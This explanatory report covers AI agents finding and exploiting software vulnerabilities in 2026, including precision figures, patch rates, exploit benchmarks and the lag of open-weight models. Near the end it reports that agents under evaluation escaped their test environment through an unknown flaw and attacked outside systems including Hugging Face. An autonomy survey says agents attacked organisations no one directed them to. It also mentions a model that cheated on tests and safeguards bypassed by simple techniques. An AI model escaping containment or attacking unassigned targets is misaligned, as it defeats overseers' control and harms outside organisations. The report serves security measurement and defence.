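In 30 days the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. These totals rely on the product's own severity ratings. Its work on open-source projects had also led to 14 CVE records, a firmer measure, though other people had also reported two of those flaws. The 14 include memory errors in the encryption library GnuTLS and a logic flaw in Gogs, a program for hosting code, that lets someone bypass two-factor login.

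In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run found 948, each of which lets an ordinary user gain complete control of the machine. The kernel has more than 40 million lines, so a first group of agents picked out the parts that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach. This left 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines in total, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article. The average target was therefore about 560 lines long.

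Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the later stages. A second group of agents read the selected code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents triggered 1,724 of them in virtual machines, and a further group tried to write exploits for the most promising ones. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI's cost also covers exploits and patches, so it can't be compared directly with the $20,000 for OpenBSD.

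OpenAI's previous attempt, in July 2026, is a better comparison. ENTER.CO reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and produced 5.7 times as many. A longer search with the same tools would normally cost more per exploit as the easy flaws run out, but here that cost fell by more than half. If OpenAI left the scaffold largely unchanged, most of the improvement came from the model.

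## Checking that a finding is real and new

OpenAI's agents failed to trigger 584 of the possible bugs they had reported in the Linux kernel. These may have been mistakes, or real bugs that the agents couldn't work out how to reach. A bug that an agent has triggered may still be harmless or already known to the kernel's developers. Published success rates depend heavily on which of these possibilities have been ruled out.

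### From a crash to an accepted report

Suppose an agent reports that a type 7 message of length 200 overflows the buffer in the invented program. Somebody first has to reproduce the failure by sending the same message to a clean copy of the program. This exposes reports in which the agent altered the program, misread the output or never ran the test.

The same message then goes to a version of the program with a sanitizer, which shows whether an illegal write occurred and which line of code made it. This check is needed because programs also crash for harmless reasons, such as running out of memory.

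Next, a reviewer considers whether an attacker could send this message and what they would gain. The agent may have called the copying routine directly, with a length the rest of the program would never let through. In that case the sanitizer's report would be accurate, but no user would be in danger. For Mythos Preview's findings, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces each bug, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes the report to the maintainer.

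The maintainer then decides whether to accept the report. They may agree that the bug is real but decline to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

Someone also has to search for duplicates in the project's bug tracker, its recent patches, the CVE catalogue and the finder's own earlier reports. One mistake can cause crashes in several places, so duplicates are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the programme's published totals fell between October and November 2026, mainly because many reports it had sent turned out to duplicate its other findings.

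### Why logic flaws are harder to confirm

A sanitizer can be nearly perfect because it enforces the same rule for every program, whatever the program is meant to do. It tracks which memory the program has reserved and checks each access against that record. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false alarms in their FFmpeg findings.

The type 9 message that deletes another user's record doesn't break any such rule. Reproducing the report shows only that the record disappears, and the developers of a shared noticeboard might want to let any user delete any entry.

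Someone could write the developers' intention as a test, such as "user B must not be able to delete user A's record", which a computer could check exactly. But if the agent that reported the flaw also wrote the test, any misunderstanding in the report would carry over into the test.

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes intended from actual behaviour. When they published in April 2026, developers had not patched any of the logic flaws in web applications that Anthropic had disclosed, so readers could not check the examples. By November, some evidence was available because Anthropic's dashboard (2026) linked several such flaws to public CVE records. One of these flaws let an attacker bypass the login of the messaging program Rocket.Chat and become an administrator.

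### How often reports prove real

Precision is the share of reported findings that prove to be real. The table compares figures for agents with figures for all reports to curl, however they were produced.

| Reports | Who judged them | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Confirmed after Anthropic reported them | 112 of 112 | 100% |
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects, rated high or critical by the model, May 2026 | Mostly six outside firms | 1,587 of 1,752 | 90.6% |
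| All Claude models on open-source projects, November 2026 | Outside firms | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94.2% |
| XBOW's agent, June 2025 | The organisations that received the reports | About 638 of 886 | 72% |
| Everyone who reported to curl, 2025 | curl's maintainers | Total not given | Below 5% |

Finding no false reports among 112 is strong evidence that false alarms are rare, but by a standard 95% confidence calculation, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. The reported bugs were also mainly of a kind that a sanitizer can confirm before anyone sends a report.

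Selection affects the other figures too. The security company XBOW sent its agent's findings to bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Lbath and colleagues note that XBOW's staff reviewed the reports first, so the 72% reflects the work of both the agent and its human reviewers. The figure also covers only closed reports. Of the 1,060 reports XBOW had submitted, 174 were not yet closed, so the final share could be anywhere from 60% to 77%, depending on their outcomes.

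The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 (about 17%) of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced by November. Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most severe, so if these are more or less likely to be real than the rest, the 94.2% figure is wrong for the full set. In May, Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of Mythos Preview's 6,202 high- or critical-rated findings in open-source code were real flaws that deserved such a rating. It based this estimate on extrapolating from the 1,752 findings that had been reviewed.

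Who checks a finding also matters. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms the bug, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

Maintainers can be much stricter. According to Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Mythos Preview's report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, found the word amusing because the model itself had done the confirming. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, summarises the result as three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability. Five reports are too few to compare with 1,752, but they came from the same model and were judged by the project's own maintainers.

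Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He also doubts Anthropic's precision figure, then 91.4%, because Anthropic's public list showed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and relists the finding, and an unfixed flaw may still be real.

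His comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, Anthropic's contractors had given exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers may know better how people use their software, or they may underrate flaws in their own work. Either way, counts of "critical" flaws based on the model's own ratings are probably too high.

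### What happened at curl

The 5% at curl covers everyone who sent a report, including people who passed on a chatbot's answer without checking it, so it doesn't measure the precision of a good agent. The project had run a bug bounty for years, and in *curl bug-bounty stats* Stenberg counted 73 confirmed vulnerabilities among 477 reports, or about 15%. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed a surge of "AI slop" and a decline in the quality of the other reports, which he suspected came from people AI had also misled. He also said earlier researchers might already have found the easy flaws. The project ended its bounty in January 2026.

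A few months later, in April, Stenberg (2026) described a different problem in *High-Quality Chaos*. He wrote that slop was no longer a problem and the confirmed share had returned to 15–16%, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. As a result, curl was confirming roughly six times as many vulnerabilities per month. More of the reports not confirmed as vulnerabilities also described genuine bugs, and almost every report now involved AI.

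Better models probably explain much of this recovery. But curl had also stopped paying for reports, which removed a reason to send bad ones, and Stenberg's figures don't separate the two effects.

Accurate reports still take time to check. By May the curl project was getting more than one a day, typically long and detailed, and Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying he was working more than ever. Six volunteers assess all the reports (Stenberg (2026), in *The 2026 curl team*). The release planned for 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the team brought it forward by a few weeks because one was serious (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

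### The flaws that a search misses

If an agent reports ten flaws and nine are real, its precision is 90%, whether the program contains 12 flaws or 1,200. Calculating its recall, the share of the program's flaws that it found, requires knowing the total. That total is known only in tests with planted flaws, such as the AI Cyber Challenge.

Comparing the flaws found by two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered, since a small overlap suggests that many do. But tools tend to miss the same difficult flaws, which makes such estimates too low.

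An agent can also improve its precision by reporting only the flaws it rates as very likely to be real, but it then misses more real flaws. Two agents with the same precision may therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker, who needs only a few good flaws, or to a defender, who wants to find all of them.

### New to whom?

A flaw can be new to the software's developers, which is the usual meaning of zero-day. It can also be new to the public, meaning that no public advisory, patch or discussion mentions it, or new to everyone.

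The SQLite flaw that Google announced in July 2025 was unknown to SQLite's developers, but attackers had already found it. If somebody has reported a flaw privately, the developers know about it but the public does not. Nobody can confirm that a flaw is new to everyone, because intelligence agencies, criminals and others who keep flaws for their own use have good reason to stay silent.

The right sense of "previously unknown" depends on the question. Users are at risk from a flaw that the developers don't know about and therefore haven't fixed. Whether a model could have recalled a published account depends on whether the flaw was public, so an agent that finds a flaw known only to a few criminals has still found it without reading about it.

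A finding can also stop being new while it waits for review. Garrity identified 18 findings that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Claude may have found some of these before anyone else did.

### When several people find the same flaw

The estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year comes from a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. If the chance is the same all year round, the risk of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is

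1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

At that rate, the chance of rediscovery would take almost 12 years to reach 50%. A finder who kept a flaw secret for three months would run little risk of someone else finding it, and so would an attacker who kept one for later use.

In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks. Lbath and colleagues add that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. One case doesn't establish a new annual rate, but there is good reason to expect more like it. RAND's figure dates from when people chose their own methods and followed their own interests. Now many people run the same few models on the same popular programs, so they should find the same flaws more often.

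The Linux kernel's maintainers ask anyone who finds a bug with a language model to treat it as public.

### Proving possession without revealing the flaw

A company that has found thousands of unpatched flaws can't publish them as evidence, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each report, a short string calculated from the full text by a fixed mathematical procedure. Changing a single character of the report completely changes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the report from the string or to write a different report that has the same one.

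Anthropic puts the hash of a report on a public list, and when it later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash. If the two hashes match, Anthropic must have had exactly that text when it published the first one. The report includes the project's name, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the proof. The list had 7,349 entries in November 2026.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from a hash until the report is released. Carlini and colleagues point out that the hidden file could be empty. After the release, outsiders can read the report, but the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, that a model rather than a person found it, or that nobody else had found it earlier.

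The hash doesn't prove the finding's stated date either. Anthropic takes each entry's date from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the day they first saw the hash. According to Garrity, Anthropic had updated the list only twice by about the beginning of September, both times in bulk.

A dishonest finder could publish hashes of many doubtful reports and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's rules make this easier to notice because hashes stay on the list even after Anthropic withdraws a finding.

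### How the NIST-led survey rates autonomy

High precision is weaker evidence of an agent's ability if people prepared every target or helped the agent whenever it got stuck. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate autonomy separately from correctness, on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Contributes nothing to the task |
| A1 | Advises a person, who carries out every action |
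| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person has laid down |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human help |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

Having a person check the results afterwards doesn't lower the level, but a level counts only if most of the results hold up. The survey calls precision "expert" if results hold up about as often as a human expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published a rate for experts. The top category is for expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

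To apply the scale, the researchers collected 53,057 sources. A language model ranked the most relevant ones, and Claude agents read the top 1,100 in full. The agents supported each rating with a quotation, which a script compared with the original. Two of the researchers then reviewed every dated step in the results.

By this measure, an agent first searched unattended with expert precision in August 2025. It examined Android apps and itself confirmed 97% of the zero-days it had reported. Mythos Preview reached the top category in May 2026, largely because of the 90.6% figure. The only systems at A5 are agents that attacked outside organisations during evaluations in and after July 2026, although no one had directed them to those targets.

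The survey has not yet gone through peer review. In a first comparison, the two researchers agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in 10 of 16 cases. After they clarified the rules and had the agents rescore everything, agreement rose to 15 of 16. This is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the rules to their own judgement. The scale also records the best result anyone has shown, so a typical user may do much worse.

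### What the CVE records show

The survey also looked for effects in public records. New CVE records more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, and the monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Every class of vulnerability contributed, but six organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, accounted for two thirds of the increase.

From July to October 2026, records of flaws that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Agents have found flaws this old in software such as OpenBSD and FFmpeg. However, Lbath and colleagues could date most of the kernel's flaws but only 2–3% of the others, so this result covers a small part of all software.

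In 2025, 268 records named an AI system as the finder. From January to October 2026, 2,290 did, which is still under 3% of the year's records. This count is a minimum, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and a researcher who used an agent may give only their own name.

The total increase of about 50,000 is no better an estimate of AI's contribution. More people may be looking for flaws with older tools, and the count also rises when an issuer starts to request records for bugs it used to fix quietly, even if nobody finds more bugs. Records also don't correspond exactly to flaws, since at least four of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE records each. The share due to language models could therefore be almost anywhere between these limits, although the timing and the age of the flaws suggest that it is well above 3%.

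Two other changes fit that interpretation. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as in 2025, as one would expect if they had begun to run agents on their own code. In earlier years, that number had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 a year. People with no earlier credit since 2018 received 70% of the credits for finding flaws, up from 51%.

### How many reports lead to a fix

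A patch from the maintainer is good evidence that a report was right and useful. Lbath and colleagues compared how often reports led to patches in different programmes.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester of the Linux kernel, within 90 days, 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
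| Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, to June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

The first three programmes sent small numbers of selected reports, while the others sent reports in bulk. Syzbot's results predate language-model agents, so a low share of fixes is not unique to AI. The programmes also differ in their targets, the severity of the flaws and how long maintainers have had to respond, so the table can't show how much the reporting method matters.

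In June 2026, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic's dashboard at the time showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November, the share had doubled to 12%, while the number of reports had more than tripled.

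Anthropic gave three reasons for the low fix rate in May: many reports were only weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers are so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Only the first reason is much weaker now. Some maintainers prefer to receive reports directly from Anthropic, but these reports have not gone through an outside firm. By November they made up 63% of the total. Some are certainly false, but a fix rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% are.

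Maintainers who do fix flaws take about as long as before. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, the yearly median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers fixed flaws faster in 2026 when the report named an AI finder, taking a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general.

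## From a flaw to a working exploit

A reported flaw typically goes unfixed for three to four months, but an attacker who learns of it in that time still has to build a working exploit. Until 2026, language models were poor at this. Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at building exploits without help was close to zero.

### What the defences block

In the invented program, a long type 7 message can overwrite the return address, which lies a few bytes past the end of the buffer. In an older program, that might be enough to take control. A modern compiler can put a secret random value between the buffer and the return address and add a check that stops the program if the value has changed. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the secret value first, so the program stops before the attacker takes control.

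The two protections that AEG did not try to bypass are also standard now. One makes memory addresses unpredictable, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. The other bans running data as code, so the attacker can't simply send their own program inside the message. Browsers add a sandbox, and the operating system keeps ordinary programs away from its kernel, the core that controls the whole machine.

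A single flaw usually permits only one forbidden action, such as reading or writing some memory. Carlini and colleagues use the Linux kernel to explain why one flaw is rarely enough. The kernel's location in memory is random, so an attacker who can write anywhere still doesn't know what they are overwriting. They need a second flaw that lets them read memory and learn the location. An attack through a browser may need another flaw to escape the sandbox and yet another to control the operating system.

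Security researchers call such a combination a chain. A program can contain many flaws and still offer no usable attack, because none of them provides the missing step. A chain can also fail at any step. If each of four steps works 80% of the time, the chain works only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner.

This secret value didn't protect the flawed code in FreeBSD, which also doesn't randomise the location of its kernel. An outside company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. Mythos Preview exploited it with no guidance after the first request.

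Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken some defences more than others. Address randomisation stops an attacker who lacks the right information. Other measures mostly make an attack tedious, and a model can work through tedious steps quickly, with many copies running at once.

### Exploits for Firefox and other software

Anthropic's best-known figures come from tests on Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws there only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. It partially succeeded in 29 further attempts, gaining control of a processor register.

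The target was a test harness that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web content. It had no sandbox and lacked the browser's other outer defences, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over a user's computer by itself. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks, so Mythos Preview's 181 exploits must have used many of the same flaws repeatedly. The experiment is good evidence of a large difference between the two models, but much weaker evidence about attacks on real browsers.

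The test on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs was harder in one respect, because the model had to find a flaw before it could exploit it. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-point scale, where the fifth grade meant the model could control what the program did next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third grade once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets, or about one run in 700. For every takeover, it produced about 60 crashes in the two lowest grades, so most of its crashes were far from a usable attack.

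Anthropic also reports exploits for every major browser. For several of them, Mythos Preview found the necessary flaws and combined them without help. Researchers then worked with the model to make the attacks more serious, in one case producing a web page that could write to a visitor's operating system kernel. Nobody had patched the flaws when Anthropic published its account in April 2026, so outsiders could not check its claims.

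Two academic benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because they give every model the same known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on both. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built one of them, ExploitBench, from 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to get past V8's own sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. A program checks 16 steps on the way to full control of the V8 process, which is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab.

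All the models could trigger the flaws. In six attempts at each of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview gained full control with 21. No other model gained full control with any of them under the same conditions, though one did so with two flaws when using its developer's own scaffold.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws from open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to get unauthorised code to run. In the main test, which had the defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview also reached the goal on 69 other tasks without using the intended flaw. The main score excludes these, although an attacker could use such exploits too.

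In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a 2023 V8 flaw that worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique. Because the flaw was old and had public exploits, the model's training data may have given it a good deal of help at the start, but it seems to have found the better method itself.

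The memory defences are irrelevant to some software, such as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. A mistake in a contract's rules can let somebody take the money directly. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 in simulation, taking about $35 million at the prices of the day.

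### Where Mythos Preview failed

Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layered defences.

It did succeed when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws to gain complete control. An attacker with an account can run programs on the machine and watch what happens, while one on the network can only send messages and look at the replies. The 948 kernel exploits that OpenAI reported in October 2026 also start from an ordinary user's account, so they don't show that agents can now break in over the network.

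Mythos Preview also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on a shared computer. The flaw let one customer's system write to the host's memory, and crashing the host this way would be easy. The slice-number flaw in FFmpeg is a less clear case, because Anthropic judged that it would be hard to exploit but reported no failed attempt.

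These failures date from early 2026 and involve one model, but they fit the benchmark results, in which success became rarer as the number of barriers rose.

### Starting from a patch

The patch for an N-day vulnerability shows an attacker where to look. The system that Brumley and colleagues built in 2008 could turn a patch into an exploit within minutes, but current software has far more defences to get past.

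Anthropic's first N-day test, in April 2026, used 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. Mythos Preview picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Because the flaws were old, the model could have read about some of them, and in a few cases it cited published walkthroughs. The two exploits Anthropic described in detail needed a permission that most hardened machines disable.

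The follow-up study had better controls. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) chose 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. The Windows flaws became public after the training cutoff of every tested model. For Firefox, the model got the source code changes without the developers' test for the flaw. For Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish, it got the old and new machine code, a comparison of the two and Microsoft's short advisory. The model had no internet access.

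In both parts, the model had to trigger the flaw and then exploit it. A Firefox exploit had to read a secret file that JavaScript should never be able to reach, and a Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the system. Each model had three attempts at each step. Opus 4.8 was the strongest publicly available model that Anthropic tested, and the researchers switched off its safeguards.

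| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 0 | 8 |

The models were fairly close at triggering flaws but far apart at exploiting them. In some attempts, Opus 4.8 had several pieces of a Windows exploit but couldn't combine them. The models also differed in how consistently they triggered flaws. When Xiao and colleagues gave each model 50 attempts at every Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

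Triggering the 18 Windows flaws cost about $2,200, or $122 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each, about 16 times the cost of triggering a flaw.

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and its eighth within about 12 hours. These times count only the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and an attacker could match them only by working on all the flaws in parallel. Even so, the first exploit would have been ready about 18 days before Firefox users could install the repaired version, because Mozilla publishes source code changes before it ships them. The test again used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would have needed more work.

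Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues think such ratings may need to change, and point out that Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14. The model also gained full control through a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". This is better evidence, because Microsoft's ratings concern exploitation and triggering a flaw only causes a crash.

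### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, partly to give defenders time before attackers had anything similar. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. About three months later, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one benchmark, ExploitBench. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports both counts in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

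The rates are 12% and 14%, and a difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. The 14% rate is roughly consistent with Mythos Preview's earlier result of 21 flaws out of 41, which counted a flaw as exploited if any of six attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 14% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed about 60% of the time, or for about 24 of the 41 flaws.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker on other tests. On a set of 100 tasks from Anthropic's own exploit benchmark, it gained full control in only 4%, though its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Z.ai's own figures put it well behind Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These scores are much higher than 12%, probably because they give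 credit for intermediate steps. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, so Mythos 5 also gained more from the extra time. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures when it announced them.

GLM-5.3 can also work on flaws outside benchmarks. Kumari describes how Anthropic's researchers used it to find several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model then combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version of the model turned a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one into a working exploit chain. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and it cost $20.40. That figure covers one success with some human help, so it isn't comparable to the Windows average of $2,000.

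Two government institutes have estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, by working out how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight ones do now.

| Institute | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
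| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), September 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Leading US models on a combined index | About 4 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the gap appears to be shrinking. In a separate assessment, CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The upper end of AISI's range is less certain because it rests on only a few simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Those networks also had no active defenders.

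These estimates cover more than writing exploits. The Italian article *Anthropic*, from IlSoftware.it, gives some of the results behind CAISI's September estimate, including a score of 9.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview had scored 17%, though the conditions may have differed.

The gap is wider in attacks with many stages. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to break into simulated networks, move between machines and extract data. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, completed nine of ten in another Irregular assessment. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex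 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that the two sets of tests were not identical, but the difference in results is large enough to matter.

A four-month lag also has different consequences for an open-weight model, since its developer can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but anyone with the weights can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests.

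### Attacks outside the laboratory

If exploits have become this cheap, attacks should follow disclosure more quickly. Xiao and colleagues cite older cases for comparison. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a public exploit for the 2023 Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

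Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records showing when exploits appeared and when flaws were listed as exploited. They found that the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably, even though the number of disclosed flaws had more than doubled.

Mandiant's M-Trends report for 2026 seems to contradict this. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a blog post that summarises the report, the average exploit now arrives a week before the patch. The two findings may be compatible, because exploits that arrive before the patch count as negative times, and a few very early ones can pull the average below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is a week before the patch. Mandiant's figure may therefore reflect greater use of zero-days more than faster work on N-days, and it doesn't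 show that AI was responsible for either.

Early activity is also easy to mistake for evidence of a new exploit. The same blog post reports that scanners targeted PraisonAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, less than four hours after a flaw in it became public. Scanning for vulnerable machines has been automated for many years and requires no new exploit.

Several factors could explain why the public records show so little change. For most of 2026 the best exploit-writing model was available only to selected partners, and GLM-5.3 had been out for about three months when Lbath and colleagues published. Lists of exploited flaws include only attacks that somebody noticed. An attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that all three take time and money. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress,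 make the related argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe.

Models have nevertheless attacked real systems without an attacker directing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and then attacked several outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

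## What the findings owe to training text

The flaw that OpenAI's agents used to leave their test environment in July 2026 was previously unknown, so their training data is unlikely to have described it. The agents could still have learned how to exploit such a flaw from published accounts of other attacks. A finding like this is strong evidence that a model isn't repeating a memorised answer, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same without any exploit text in its training data.

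### The argument from unknown flaws

Carlini and colleagues moved their testing to zero-days partly because success on a known flaw may show only that the model remembered the solution. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Nobody knew of the flaw, so the training data contained no description of it.
2. The agent found the flaw and proved that it was real.
3. The model therefore didn't recall the flaw from its training data.

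They conclude that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine", but they don't claim that the model's ability is independent of exploit text.

It is fairly certain that the agent itself found the vulnerabilities Anthropic has documented. The agent worked offline and supported its findings with crashes or working exploits. People chose the target and built the scaffold, but they didn't tell the model where the flaw was. It is less certain that no description of these vulnerabilities already existed.

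### Unreported flaws with a public history

Suppose a developer of the invented program notices the missing comparison, adds it to the newest version and describes the change as "tidy up message parsing". Nobody publishes an advisory or a CVE record. A company that ships an older copy still has a vulnerability that nobody has reported, although the fix is public and a model may have trained on it. Garrity's 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them show that fixes can come before reports, but some of those fixes may be too recent to have been in the training data.

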